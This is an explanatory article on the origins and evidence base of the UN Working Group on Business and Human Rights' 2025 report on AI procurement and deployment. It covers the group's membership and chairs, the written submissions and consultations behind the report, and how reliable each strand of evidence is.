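# Pichamon Yeophantong and the UN Working Group's 2025 report on AI procurement and deployment: origins and method

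## Who prepared the report, and why

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, is a report on how governments and companies buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build. The report (UN document A/HRC/59/53) is dated 14 May 2025 and has 21 pages and 69 numbered paragraphs. Lyra Jakulevičienė, then chair of the Working Group, presented it in Geneva on 19 June 2025 to the Human Rights Council, the 47-state body that oversees the UN's human rights work.

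Jakulevičienė told the Council that many states and businesses acquire and deploy AI without adequate safeguards for human rights, according to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the session by a Geneva human rights organisation. The experts want states to make human rights checks compulsory and businesses to disclose when they use AI. They also call for "red lines", meaning uses of AI that states should prohibit whatever the safeguards. Jakulevičienė's examples were remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it), according to ReliefWeb's copy of the UN press release, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

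### The five experts

The Working Group has five members, all independent experts. The Human Rights Council created it in June 2011 for three years and renewed its mandate in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Working Group* records. The Council most recently renewed the mandate, for another three years and without a vote, at the session that ended on 8 July 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026). The group's longer name, used in official documents, describes its subject as "the issue of human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises".

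The Working Group promotes the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for states and companies. Its members visit countries, publish guidance and report every year to the UN Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly. They also chair the annual Forum on Business and Human Rights, which drew nearly 4,000 registered participants from 156 countries in November 2024 (UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, *Thirteenth session of the Forum on Business and Human Rights*, 2025). AI was one topic in a series of reports. The group's 2024 report to the Council concerned investors (UN Geneva, 2024), and the Council scheduled a debate on its report about agribusiness and food security for June 2026 (UN Human Rights Council, 2026).

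Members receive no UN salary and serve in their individual capacity. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, is their secretariat, but it attaches a notice to their statements that the views are the experts' own and do not necessarily represent the UN's. The same is true of the AI report, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the position of the UN or of the states on the Council.

The report is not binding. States comment on such a report in a debate that the UN calls an interactive dialogue, and they may then act on the recommendations or ignore them. GCHRAGD reports that in June 2025 Belgium praised the guidance as valuable and Brazil welcomed the favourable mention of its consultations on a national AI bill. Bolivia's delegation favoured legally binding initiatives, with voluntary guidelines as a complement.

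An advisory report can still carry weight if other people use it. In ILGA's *HRC62 Joint NGO end of session statement*, thirteen non-governmental organisations welcomed the Working Group's 2026 renewal and called the group "essential" for making businesses answer for abuses, partly because it develops the standards that campaigners appeal to. These organisations are hardly neutral, since they depend on that work. But they also urged states to use the group's newest guidance, on the consent of Indigenous Peoples to business projects, which gives a fair idea of how the group's influence operates.

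### The Guiding Principles and due diligence

The Guiding Principles are 31 short standards with a commentary. John Ruggie, then the UN's special representative on business and human rights, proposed them, and the Council endorsed them in June 2011 in the same resolution that created the Working Group. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises their structure as three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuses, including abuses by companies.
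- Businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, which extends to harm connected with their suppliers and products.
- People whom a business has harmed should have access to remedy, for instance through a court, a regulator or a company's own complaints procedure.

The principles are not a treaty. The state's duty to protect human rights restates obligations that governments already have under international law. The responsibility of business to respect those rights is an expectation of conduct, which is legally binding only where legislatures make it so. The European Union, for example, adopted a directive in June 2024 that requires large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment.

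Human rights due diligence is a company's main responsibility under the Guiding Principles. The term comes from the corporate practice of checking a deal for risks to the buyer, but here the company checks for risks to other people. The process has four steps, which the company repeats for as long as the activity continues.

Suppose that a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants.

1. **Identify the harm.** The chain asks the vendor what the ranking depends on and compares how the software treats different groups. It finds that gaps in employment push applicants down the list, which works against mothers and people who have been ill.
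2. **Act on it.** The chain has the vendor remove that factor, and in the meantime a member of staff reads every application that the software ranked low. If the vendor refuses to make the change, the chain can end the contract.
3. **Track the results.** Every few months the chain repeats the comparison and goes through the complaints it has received.
4. **Report.** The chain tells applicants that software ranks them, and it publishes what it found and what it changed.

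The supermarket did not write the software and may understand little about how it works, but it still has its own human rights responsibilities under the Guiding Principles. "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities," the experts said in the press release that ReliefWeb carried. An applicant who had missed out on a job because of the ranking would have a claim under the third pillar, and the supermarket would need a way to hear that claim and remedy the harm.

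### Who held the chair, and Yeophantong's part

The Working Group's chair passes from member to member, often within a year, which has made it easy to attach the wrong name to the AI report. Published sources show who was chair and when. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the posts for July 2022 and January 2024, and the programme of the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2024) names the chair that November. For 2025, the signatures on two joint statements by UN experts identify the chair. The New Zealand news site Scoop republished both statements, *The New US Administration Must Recommit To Human Rights* (2025) and *US Sanctions On Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese Threaten Human Rights System* (2025).

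| Date | Chairperson | Vice-Chairperson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | Fernanda Hopenhaym | Pichamon Yeophantong |
| 1 January 2024 | Robert McCorquodale | Fernanda Hopenhaym |
| November 2024 | Fernanda Hopenhaym | Lyra Jakulevičienė |
| 27 February 2025 | Lyra Jakulevičienė | Pichamon Yeophantong |
| 8 August 2025 | Pichamon Yeophantong | Damilola Olawuyi |

Jakulevičienė was still chair on 19 June 2025, and Yeophantong had taken over by 8 August. Public work on the AI report had started by November 2024, under Hopenhaym, when the Working Group held a consultation on it at the Forum. The group finished and presented the report under Jakulevičienė, with Yeophantong as Vice-Chairperson. The five people in the table were also the members in 2025. Jakulevičienė was the newest; the Resource Centre's 2024 list still has Elżbieta Karska as the fifth member.

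Yeophantong is a political scientist and associate professor at Deakin University in Australia, where she leads research at the Centre for Future Defence and National Security. She does field research on business and human rights and on the political economy of sustainable development in the Asia-Pacific, according to her OECD biography, *Pichamon Yeophantong*. On a fellowship from the Australian Research Council, she runs a project on environmental justice and human rights as well as the Responsible Business Lab. She has a doctorate from the Australian National University and held posts at the University of New South Wales, Princeton and Oxford before Deakin. She has advised Oxfam and the Australian Water Partnership, among others. In 2018 she won an Australian "Future Leader" prize for her work with women leaders and environmental defenders in Southeast Asia.

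AI does not appear in that biography. A search found no public statements by Yeophantong on AI or on the 2025 report, though some may exist. Her visible role in that year's work was on the group's other 2025 report, on migration, which went to the General Assembly. She moderated the consultation for it at the November 2024 Forum.

It is impossible to say which passages of the AI report, if any, reflect Yeophantong's views in particular, because the Working Group's five members speak jointly in it and its conclusions belong equally to all of them. The cover lists the Working Group as the author and names no individual. The press release quotes Jakulevičienė by name as Chairperson and attributes everything else to "the experts".

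### How the group came to AI purchasing

The Working Group had addressed state purchasing long before it took up AI. Its 2018 report to the Council, A/HRC/38/48, is the one the experts now cite for how due diligence applies to such purchasing. The reasoning goes back to the commentary on principle 6 of the Guiding Principles. Governments buy a great deal from companies, which gives them "unique opportunities to promote awareness of and respect for human rights" among those companies. A ministry can write conditions into a tender, and it can reject a product before it harms anyone. In 2025 the Working Group applied the same reasoning to AI procurement, which it said "is no exception".

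The experts concede that governments are in a weaker position when buying AI than when buying most other things. Only a few large businesses design and develop AI, which narrows the buyer's choice and can leave a public service dependent on one vendor. Sellers usually know far more than procurement officials about how a system works and what results it produces, and officials have little time to examine vendors' claims. A requirement to check first only works if the buyer is able to check, which is presumably why the experts also call for training public officials.

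The group's review of the first ten years of the Guiding Principles, completed in 2021, seems to have supplied a premise for the AI report more than a plan. In that review, the members acknowledged that digital technologies were essential for reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The 2025 report starts from this point. It says that AI might make finance more efficient, reduce hunger through precision farming and lower the cost of healthcare, but that technology products and services can damage "virtually all internationally recognized human rights".

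OHCHR's B-Tech project, which works out what the Guiding Principles require of technology companies, had already covered much of the developers' side. Its publications include a paper on generative AI and a taxonomy of the human rights harms it can cause. The Working Group refers readers to B-Tech for technology companies' responsibilities and concentrates on organisations that buy from them. The UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2024) had announced this focus in its programme, which described the coming report as one about states and "non-tech businesses".

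The two efforts ran at the same time. Digital Watch's *Human Rights Council (HRC) 59th session* lists an OHCHR report on the Guiding Principles and technology companies at the same Council session that received the AI report. On 20 June 2025, the day after Jakulevičienė's presentation, the Working Group and B-Tech held a joint event, listed in the UN Human Rights Council's calendar as *Advancing Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

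The experts' first reason for the report is the pace of AI adoption. They write that states and businesses are taking up AI in a rapid and "mainly unregulated" way, and that channels for seeking redress are struggling to keep up. The Working Group counts over 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 governance initiatives built on ethics, responsibility or safety, but it sees a lack of law requiring those who buy and deploy AI to protect human rights. It finds gaps even in the strongest examples. The European Union's AI Act bans certain systems inside the Union but lets companies export them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty in the field, covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each signatory decide how far its measures apply to other private firms.

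The experts support some parts of this diagnosis better than others. The gaps in the Act and the convention are visible in the texts themselves. For the claim that innovation is outpacing regulation, the experts cite a 2024 book on digital technologies and public procurement by the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells. They base their broader finding, that legislation on the purchase and use of AI still has significant gaps, on what people told them in meetings and in the written evidence that OHCHR invited in January 2025.

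## The call for input and the written submissions

OHCHR gathered the written evidence through a call for input, a public invitation it posts on its website when UN experts are preparing a report. The call's title began "The Use of Artificial Intelligence" and also named the Guiding Principles. The deadline was 15 January 2025, according to *UN Deadlines*, a list of opportunities to send evidence to the UN published by The Advocates for Human Rights. The Working Group wanted good practices, lessons learned and material for its recommendations, according to a summary by one contributor, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (*59th HRC submission from ICCR / IAHR on The Use of AI*, 2025).

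### OHCHR's eleven questions

The call had a set of questions for "other stakeholders", a category under which both civil society groups and investors replied. APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, reprints all eleven. In shortened form, they were:

1. What are the main human rights risks when states buy and deploy AI?
2. What are the main risks when businesses outside the technology sector do so?
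3. Which policies or laws address the risks from states' use of AI, and how could governments strengthen them?
4. Are there positive business practices that include human rights requirements in buying and deploying AI?
5. How have businesses outside the technology sector covered AI in their human rights due diligence?
6. How can businesses and states involve the people at risk, including workers?
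7. Are there positive practices of businesses providing remedy for harm to which they contributed?
8. Are there positive practices in the remedies that states provide?
9. Which state remedies can victims use, and which court cases are relevant?
10. Does anyone protect human rights defenders who are at risk from AI systems?
11. Is there anything else that the Working Group should know?

OHCHR asked for good examples in questions 4, 7 and 8, but did not ask how common a practice was or whether it had reduced harm. Respondents therefore had an obvious place to mention a company's AI policy, but not to report that such a policy had failed. This probably explains why so many of the company examples in the report are favourable.

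### Who answered

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reports receiving written submissions from "over 75 States, businesses, civil society organizations and academics". The figure is the total for all four groups, and the experts do not break it down, so the number of states that contributed is unknown. Their footnotes cite twenty of the submissions, sixteen of them only once.

| Contributors | Submissions cited | What the experts cite them for |
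|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | Their own laws, consultations and algorithm registers |
| National human rights institutions | 1 | Its own guidelines on AI |
| Trade unions | 3 | Algorithm registers, a collective agreement, workers' loss of bargaining power |
| Civil society and legal groups | 8 | Harm to workers and consumers, weak remedies, an assessment method, three company examples |
| Academics and individuals | 3 | Biased data in finance and marketing, algorithm registers |
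| Businesses | 0 | None |

The contributors selected themselves. They had heard of the call and had time to answer it, and many had a position to advance. Their submissions are good evidence that something exists, since one reliable submission is enough to show that a government keeps an algorithm register or that a union has negotiated a clause about algorithms. A wide spread of contributors also gives a fair idea of the range of people's concerns.

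The 75 or so contributors volunteered, and nobody knows how they compare with the states and companies that did not write, so their submissions cannot show how common a practice or a harm is. They also cannot show whether a policy works, because that would require comparing outcomes with and without it. The experts nevertheless write that AI procurement "often" lacks transparency and that the workers most affected are "frequently" in precarious jobs. No count supports either statement, and both are best read as the experts' judgement.

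### Three submissions and their traces in the report

APC, an international network of digital rights groups, answered all eleven questions in its sixteen-page *Association for Progressive Communications submission to the UN Working Group* (2025). Apart from discrimination, APC's main worry about governments is their dependence on a few technology companies, and the experts share this concern. APC wants states to develop public digital infrastructure and to weigh costs against benefits before they buy.

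Its case study is Brazil's emergency aid programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, which one of APC's member organisations had researched. The programme's automated decisions relied on data that represented marginalised groups poorly. The people who needed the aid had no meaningful part in choosing the system, and they often had to go to court to challenge a wrong decision.

The report includes none of this. It does commend Brazil for consulting on its AI bill with groups that AI might affect, citing the Brazilian government's own submission. Both accounts may well be accurate, since they concern different things, but the report gives only the government's. The Working Group's example of pandemic aid is a case from Nigeria, taken from published research, in which automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone may have excluded people from cash transfers.

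APC had more influence on the report's treatment of remedy, which repeats some of APC's sentences with small changes. APC wrote that effective redress requires strong institutions and a deep understanding of how technology intersects with "discrimination and violence against women and marginalised communities". The experts changed the sentence's ending to "human rights violation and abuses" and added that both requirements are "currently missing". APC had made the milder claim that remedies were still emerging.

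APC also wrote that some states had begun to establish "specialised digital rights units within existing human rights institutions", but it named no state and gave no source. The Working Group repeats the claim almost word for word, without a footnote to APC. It offers the Netherlands as an example, but the footnote links to a department of the Dutch data protection authority and to the government's audit service, neither of which is a human rights institution. Anyone citing the report as evidence that such units exist would be relying on one unsupported sentence in a submission.

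The report leaves out much of what APC asked for. APC wanted the new units to work with gender equality bodies and data protection authorities. It also asked for collective complaints, because AI often harms whole communities, and for payment to people who give their time to consultations. The report does not mention technology-facilitated gender-based violence, such as online harassment of women. Several of APC's answers deal with this subject, and APC wanted companies to address it in their contracts with vendors.

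The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Response to Call for Inputs* (2025) is a joint submission by several civil society organisations. It covers AI in law enforcement, welfare, health, education and agriculture, among other sectors. The signatories call for regulation that does more than mitigate harm. The experts cite it twice on consumer issues, once on companies that use data on people's past behaviour to manipulate what they buy and once on discrimination in personalised marketing.

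The footnote for the point about marketing lists four submissions, including those of APC and the Global Digital Justice Forum. These submissions are partly connected. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, published the Brazilian research that APC used and also hosts a copy of the Forum's response. Agreement between organisations that share research and members is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones.

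Investors also replied. ICCR and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Call for Inputs* comes from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of over 300 faith- and values-based investors, and from an ICCR initiative whose members represent $14 trillion in assets. They answered questions 2 to 7 and concentrated on three subjects:

- **Energy.** Data centres use close to 1% of the world's electricity, and the investors expect AI to raise that substantially. If renewable plants meet the new demand, they are not available to replace fossil fuels elsewhere. If coal or gas plants meet it, emissions rise. In the United States, households may end up paying for the new plants and power lines through their bills.
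- **Health care.** Companies in the sector may assess their effects on human rights, but their policies often fail to connect those assessments to AI. The investors cite the backlash against the insurer UnitedHealthcare over its use of AI in denying claims.
- **Work.** Employers can use AI to watch staff, which discourages them from organising. They can also set pay by formulas that keep changing with location, demand and individual behaviour, so that people doing similar work earn different hourly wages.

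The investors wanted shareholders to lobby governments for stronger rules and to press companies for due diligence on the AI they buy. No footnote in the report cites them. The submission may have influenced the report's one sentence of recommendations to investors and its paragraph on AI's use of energy and water, which has no footnotes. The report does not mention UnitedHealthcare or household electricity bills.

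### What governments wrote about themselves

The experts cite submissions from five governments (Brazil, the Republic of Korea, Lithuania, Estonia and Germany), each for an example from its own laws or institutions. Korea's example is a framework act on AI intended to balance innovation with safeguards for high-risk uses. Lithuania's is a parliamentary resolution on AI in the public sector. The experts mention Estonia and Germany in a passage on algorithm registers, which are public lists of the automated systems that authorities use. They write that these and other places "have also established or are in the process of establishing" registers, which leaves unclear which ones existed in May 2025.

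The report criticizes none of the five. It does criticize the Netherlands for a system to detect welfare fraud, and a Danish municipality for the Google software in its schools. Those criticisms rest on a court ruling and a regulator's decision.

A government is a reliable source for the text of its own laws, but a poor one for how officials apply them. An audit in Lithuania made it possible to compare the two. The resolution has eleven principles, including transparency, traceability and responsibility, according to the OECD's *Working Group on AI of the Future Committee of Lithuanian Parliament* (2025). Four weeks after Jakulevičienė presented the AI report, the country's state auditors published their findings on AI in the public sector. Only 15% of institutions used AI, according to the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *artificial intelligence could save up to 30 percent of working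 time* (2025). Public bodies had no clear processes for managing data and did not follow standards for managing AI, and their staff lacked skills and training. The office also found no national plans for applying AI in the public sector.

The auditors were more interested in efficiency than in human rights, and the Working Group could not have known their results. The experts also say only that the resolution emphasises human rights. Still, producing a figure like the auditors' 15% requires checking a whole set of institutions, including those that would never have answered a call for input.

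Most of the accounts of harm that the experts credit to submissions come from civil society groups and unions. Fairwork, a research project on working conditions in the digital economy, is the source on the exploitation of workers in AI supply chains and one of two sources on the pressure that AI monitoring puts on staff. The experts also cite a joint submission from the International Trade Union Confederation and three other labour organisations, which warns that AI-driven decisions may leave workers less able to negotiate fair terms. These accounts describe in general terms what AI can do to people. For specific incidents, the experts mostly cite courts, regulators and published research, so the report's best-documented cases do not rely on campaigners' claims.

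### The evidence on companies

The Working Group says businesses were among its contributors, but no footnote cites a company's own submission. The report's favourable examples of named companies came from other sources.

| Company | What the experts credit it with | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Involving stakeholders in tests of AI hiring tools | Submission from the Optim.ai Foundation |
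| H&M | A checklist for AI projects, with reviews after launch | Submission from the Centre for Advanced Studies in Cyber Law and Artificial Intelligence |
| Accenture | A procedure for raising concerns about AI | Submission from Hakakire Legal Consult |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Five principles for ethical AI | The company's website |
| Adecco | AI principles that refer to the Guiding Principles | The company's website |
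| Pfizer | Three principles for responsible AI | The company's website |
| Just Eat | A collective agreement covering algorithms | Submission from the Spanish union confederation Comisiones Obreras, and a company press release |

A company's website can prove that the company has published principles, but not that anyone follows them. Adecco, for instance, says it aims to keep a human involved in decisions about hiring and dismissal, and the experts rightly describe this as an aim.

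The experts are less careful with the examples from third parties. They write that Accenture's procedure "ensures that potential negative impacts are recognized early and addressed effectively", but do not give the number of complaints, the outcome of any complaint or the opinion of anyone who has made one. They also write that involving stakeholders improved the performance of IBM's hiring system, without giving a measurement. They do not explain how any of the three outside organisations knew what it reported. Such an organisation might be a better source than the company itself if it had inspected the system or interviewed users.

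Other submissions were much more negative. APC wrote that companies' complaints procedures for AI "remain inadequate" and that their ethics boards rarely provide meaningful remedies. ICCR and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights wrote that positive practices on remedy are rare and often emerge only after litigation. The experts had both submissions when they wrote that "several businesses" had already taken proactive measures, with Accenture as the example. Elsewhere they concede, based partly on meetings with business representatives, that corporate efforts on AI and human rights are limited. APC's submission has a similar weakness in its more hopeful passages, where it credits "leading companies" with good reporting channels for victims of abuse without naming any.

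Some of the companies are also odd choices for a report about businesses that do not develop AI. IBM develops and sells AI, Accenture builds AI systems for clients, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells the equipment that runs such systems. All three have specialists whom a hospital or supermarket chain would struggle to hire, so their practices are a poor guide to what an ordinary buyer can do.

Just Eat is the best-supported example. In 2021 the food delivery company signed the first collective agreement in Spain that gave workers a right to information about algorithms. The agreement also set up a commission to supervise changes to the algorithms. The footnote cites a union source and a company source, which have opposing interests but both confirm that the agreement exists. The experts do not report whether the commission has ever changed an algorithm.

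## Consultations, interviews and reports of abuse

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also gathered evidence through interviews with experts, open consultations with a mix of participants, regional consultations, and targeted consultations with states, businesses, civil society organisations and trade unions. It lists these in one sentence of the report, gives no dates, places or names, and does not say how many meetings were held or how many people attended.

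This makes the spoken evidence much harder to check than the written evidence. Many footnotes that cite a submission include a link to a copy on OHCHR's website, so readers can compare it with the report, but they cannot even find out whom the experts interviewed.

### Traces of the regional and targeted meetings

One finding in the report comes from "consultations with business representatives", which were probably among the targeted consultations. The experts do not credit any finding specifically to governments, unions or a region.

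One source outside the report may record a regional meeting. UN Global Compact's *Promoting responsible Business conduct in a rapidly changing context* (2024) lists a session on human rights due diligence for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Contexts", part of a series of events in Africa that October. The subject and timing fit, but they are weak evidence that the session contributed to the Working Group's report.

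In 2018 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights devoted a separate report, *Informe del Grupo de Trabajo sobre la cuestión de los derechos humanos* (2018), to a regional consultation for Latin America and the Caribbean. Other UN consultations on AI are also better documented. On 28 November 2024 Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, spoke at one about technology companies, and the institute's *AI Now Senior EU and Global Governance Lead Frederike Kaltheuner Provides Expert* (2024) includes a full recording and her text.

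### The session of 27 November 2024

The one consultation for the AI report with a clear public record took place a day earlier, at the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva. It ran from 10:00 to 11:20. In the Forum's programme, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2024) gave it five aims:

- to identify the issues, practices and trends that the report should cover;
- to highlight promising policies and regulations on AI that states and non-technology businesses buy and deploy;
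- to share examples of such businesses including AI in their human rights due diligence;
- to highlight the problems that AI causes for civil society groups, workers and human rights defenders (people who campaign for the rights of others);
- to discuss which remedies work for people whom AI has harmed.

Eighty minutes is not long for all of that. The first aim suggests that the experts were still deciding what to cover, so the session probably did more to set the agenda than to test conclusions. The second and third aims were to find promising policies and good practice, so they lean towards favourable examples, as OHCHR's questionnaire does.

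The only listed speaker is Lyra Jakulevičienė, then the group's Vice-Chairperson and dean of the law school at Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania. This may reflect the format, since organisers of a consultation come mainly to listen.

Figures for the whole Forum give a rough idea of who may have attended the session. Businesses, law firms, investors and others in the private sector made up 34% of participants, and civil society and Indigenous groups 32%, according to the report on the Forum by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. States accounted for 7% and trade unions for 1%. If the session drew a similar mix, very few union representatives would have attended, which may be one reason the experts also consulted unions separately.

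In the same document, the experts direct readers to recordings on the Forum's website. Readers could use a recording of this session to check how closely the report follows what participants said, but the experts do not cite one when describing their method.

### Six findings from consultations

Apart from their general finding about gaps in the law, the experts credit six findings to consultations.

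| Paragraph | Finding | Whom the experts credit | Other support nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | There is an "urgent need" for independent bodies to audit AI | "The Working Group's consultation" | A New York City law on audits of hiring software |
| 29 | Defence and intelligence bodies use AI with little or no transparency | The group's consultations | Exemptions for other authorities in the EU's AI Act |
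| 41 | Many businesses are at an early stage of identifying harm from AI | Business representatives | None |
| 49 | AI monitoring could make dangerous jobs safer | "Stakeholders" | None |
| 52 | People should be able to request human review of AI decisions | Consultations, "repeatedly" | An OHCHR list of harms from generative AI |
| 56 | Businesses struggle to understand how their use of AI affects human rights | "Consultations" | An older UN document |

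An unattributed summary of a meeting is decent evidence that somebody raised a point, but it cannot show how many participants agreed, whether anyone objected or how the speaker knew. The point's reliability depends largely on who made it and what they stood to gain, which the experts usually leave out.

The finding that many businesses are only beginning to look for harm is the best supported, because the experts identify the group they heard it from. Companies have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance, although some might hope for free guidance or more time to comply with new rules. Companies that send someone to a UN human rights consultation also probably take the subject more seriously than most, so the average company is unlikely to be further ahead. However, the experts do not say how many companies they mean or give their size or sector.

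The finding in paragraph 56 may not be a second confirmation, because it may rest partly or wholly on meetings held before the November 2024 consultation. The experts write that "consultations have shown" the difficulty, but they don't say these were their own. The footnote cites a document from the Council's fiftieth session. OHCHR was preparing a report for that session in early 2022, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call for input OHCHR seeks inputs on exploring the links between human*, so the document is probably about two years older than the November 2024 consultation.

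The experts' claim that independent auditors are urgently needed is too strong. A meeting can show that people want them, but the urgency depends on how well existing regulators do the job and on what audits achieve. Their example is the New York law that requires independent checks for bias in AI systems that inform employment decisions. They suggest extending the practice to AI in general but give no results from New York. It would also be useful to know whether the people calling for audits included firms that sell them.

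The finding about defence and intelligence combines two claims, that agencies use AI and that they disclose nothing about it. Outsiders can establish the lack of disclosure by searching and finding nothing. To establish that an agency uses AI, they need inside knowledge or published reporting, and the experts cite neither. Their example, footnoted to an article by the digital rights group Access Now, concerns police and migration authorities, which EU negotiators exempted from listing their high-risk AI in a public database. The exemption supports the general complaint about secrecy, but it is not evidence about armies or intelligence services.

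Monitoring air quality or workers' fatigue could improve safety in industries such as mining. The experts are right to call these benefits potential, since managers can also use a fatigue detector to see who is slowing down. In the same paragraph, the experts list tracking productivity, movement and attendance among employers' uses of AI. The suggestion that monitoring could improve safety would be more credible from a miners' union than from a company that sells the devices.

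The proposal for human review appears in a passage on finance and insurance, where AI may help to decide who gets credit or cover. The experts say it was made "repeatedly", which is the closest they come to a count in any of the six findings and suggests that more than one speaker supported it. That support is not evidence that a reviewer would correct the AI's mistakes. Elsewhere the experts are more sceptical about human oversight, and write that some automated decisions are undesirable even with it.

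### Reports about China, India and the Philippines

In a paragraph on how states use AI in public services, the experts write that they have "received reports" that China is using facial recognition for purposes that include identifying dissenters and ethnic minorities. They have also received reports that AI is being used in India and the Philippines to identify human rights defenders, including Indigenous Peoples.

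The experts do not say who that someone is. The sentence comes under the heading "States as deployers", so most readers will take it to mean the two governments, but the wording could also fit a company or a local police force. The experts also do not give a period, name a system or say how many people were affected.

The only footnote in the passage on China supports a different point, that the country's internet regulator issued a regulation in March 2025 under which nobody should be forced to verify their identity by facial recognition. The footnote links to the regulator's website and to an article on the site China Briefing. Because the regulation is about verifying identity, it neither confirms nor refutes the reports that the police use the same technology to pick people out of a crowd.

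The sentence on India and the Philippines has no footnote, although the next example in the paragraph, on cash transfers in Nigeria, has a published source.

It is also unclear how the reports reached the experts. They could have come through OHCHR's call for input, which included a question about human rights defenders at risk from AI, or through the November session, which had a related aim. The experts could have cited the reports if they were in a submission published by OHCHR, as they did with other submissions, or said that they received them privately, without identifying anyone.

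### The objections in the Council

The UN Human Rights Council scheduled its debate on the report for 10:30 to 12:15 on 19 June 2025, according to its calendar (2025). Two of the three governments objected.

According to GCHRAGD's summary, China's delegation opposed the comments on facial recognition, which it regarded as deliberate. The delegation said that using the technology for public safety was common practice and that China has rules to protect personal data and privacy. In this account, it did not address the claim about dissenters and ethnic minorities.

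*Statement by India during the Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2025) contains the full text of India's reply. Gaurav Kumar Thakur, a counsellor at the mission, agreed with the experts that the Guiding Principles should be part of AI practice. But he called the allegation an "unverified claim", rejected "unfounded insinuations" and asked for "evidence-based analysis" in future, which he considered essential to the credibility of the group's mandate. He was also surprised that the experts had not examined India's pilot projects on AI.

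Thakur was right that nobody can verify the claim from the report. He also pointed out that India's constitution and laws, including its data protection law, protect privacy and let people go to court. This argument was weaker because the allegation is about practice, and having those laws doesn't show that they are followed.

GCHRAGD's summary does not mention the Philippines among the speakers, but that absence is not evidence either way. A few paragraphs earlier, the experts had presented the country more favourably, citing a bill that would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system when suitable.

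GCHRAGD records no direct answer to China or India from Jakulevičienė, who replied for the Working Group. The closest it records is her remark that people in civil society and academia are "reporting and recording various allegations and violations" and should have a voice where others make decisions about AI. She was discussing transparency and may not have had the two objections in mind. Time was also short. Delegations from 35 states spoke, as did five intergovernmental bodies and eleven non-governmental organisations, and the session covered the group's visit to Colombia as well.

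### Protecting informants

It makes sense to withhold sources for allegations like these, because if a government does use AI to find its critics, naming a critic who reported it could put that person in danger. Even the name of a district and a month might be enough to identify someone in an Indigenous community where only two or three people deal with the UN.

The experts could have disclosed more without taking that risk, such as roughly how many reports they received, whether these came from organisations or affected people, what checks they made and whether they asked the governments for comment. They could also have looked for published research to cite alongside the private reports. In the Council debate, ARTICLE 19 (the International Centre Against Censorship) said it had documented the threat of AI surveillance, including facial recognition, to journalists and freedom of expression.

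The experts presumably found the reports credible enough to print, and a reader who trusts their judgement may give that some weight. But anyone asserting that India or the Philippines uses AI against human rights defenders needs another source. In China's case, only the alleged targets are in doubt, because its delegation defended facial recognition as a tool of public safety.

The experts disclose little about the consultations, and the need to protect informants does not explain why. Suggesting that sensors could monitor the air in a mine, for example, puts nobody in danger. It is fair to leave out the names of company representatives, who may speak more frankly if nobody will quote them. But the experts could have listed the meetings, with dates, places and the number of participants from each group, without exposing anyone.

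## How the Guiding Principles set the scope and structure

### Objectives and limits

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights set itself four objectives for the report:

- to review existing regulation and outline how states could better protect human rights when they regulate, buy and deploy AI;
- to map what businesses are already doing and clarify their responsibilities;
- to consider what remedies exist for people whom AI has affected, and how to strengthen them;
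- to give states and businesses clear guidance on applying the Guiding Principles to AI procurement and deployment.

Each of the three pillars gets one objective, and the guidance applies to all of them.

The experts define procurement as acquiring an AI system, and deployment as making it operational and available in the real world. They use the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter and a chatbot would both qualify.

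The experts then limit the report to states and businesses that do not design and develop AI themselves, and mainly to "narrow AI", meaning systems built and trained for specific tasks or fields. They add that human rights duties and responsibilities apply at every stage of a system's life, so the report's scope does not exempt developers. The report does not keep strictly to narrow AI. It mentions chatbots in the passage on customer relations, and two footnotes cite OHCHR's list of harms from generative AI.

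### Changes from the November 2024 plan

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights had planned to cover "non-tech businesses", according to the Forum programme. The final report instead covers businesses that "do not develop AI themselves", so its scope depends on what a company does, not on its sector. It covers a video-streaming company that buys hiring software, which the plan would arguably have excluded as a technology business. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model falls outside the report's scope.

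The new test is better because a company's sector does not reliably show how well it understands a product it has bought. The test is harder to apply when a company buys a model and adapts it with its own data. The experts do not say when adapting a system becomes developing one.

The plan also included the question of how states could safeguard human rights when buying and deploying AI. The final objective adds regulating AI, so much of the report's first half is about legislation.

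One of the plan's four questions concerned the "essential role" of human rights defenders in helping states and businesses to spot risks and prevent harm. The experts replaced it with the general objective about guidance, without explaining why, and defenders now appear mainly as people who need protection. The experts welcome a Council resolution against the use of digital tools to target defenders, mention the reports about India and the Philippines, and ask states for specific protective measures. They also ask civil society groups to monitor regulation and support affected people, which preserves some of the original idea. But a company that wants to know how to work with local campaigners before buying a system will find only general advice to consult stakeholders.

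### Three pillars of unequal length

The analysis takes up 50 of the report's 69 paragraphs.

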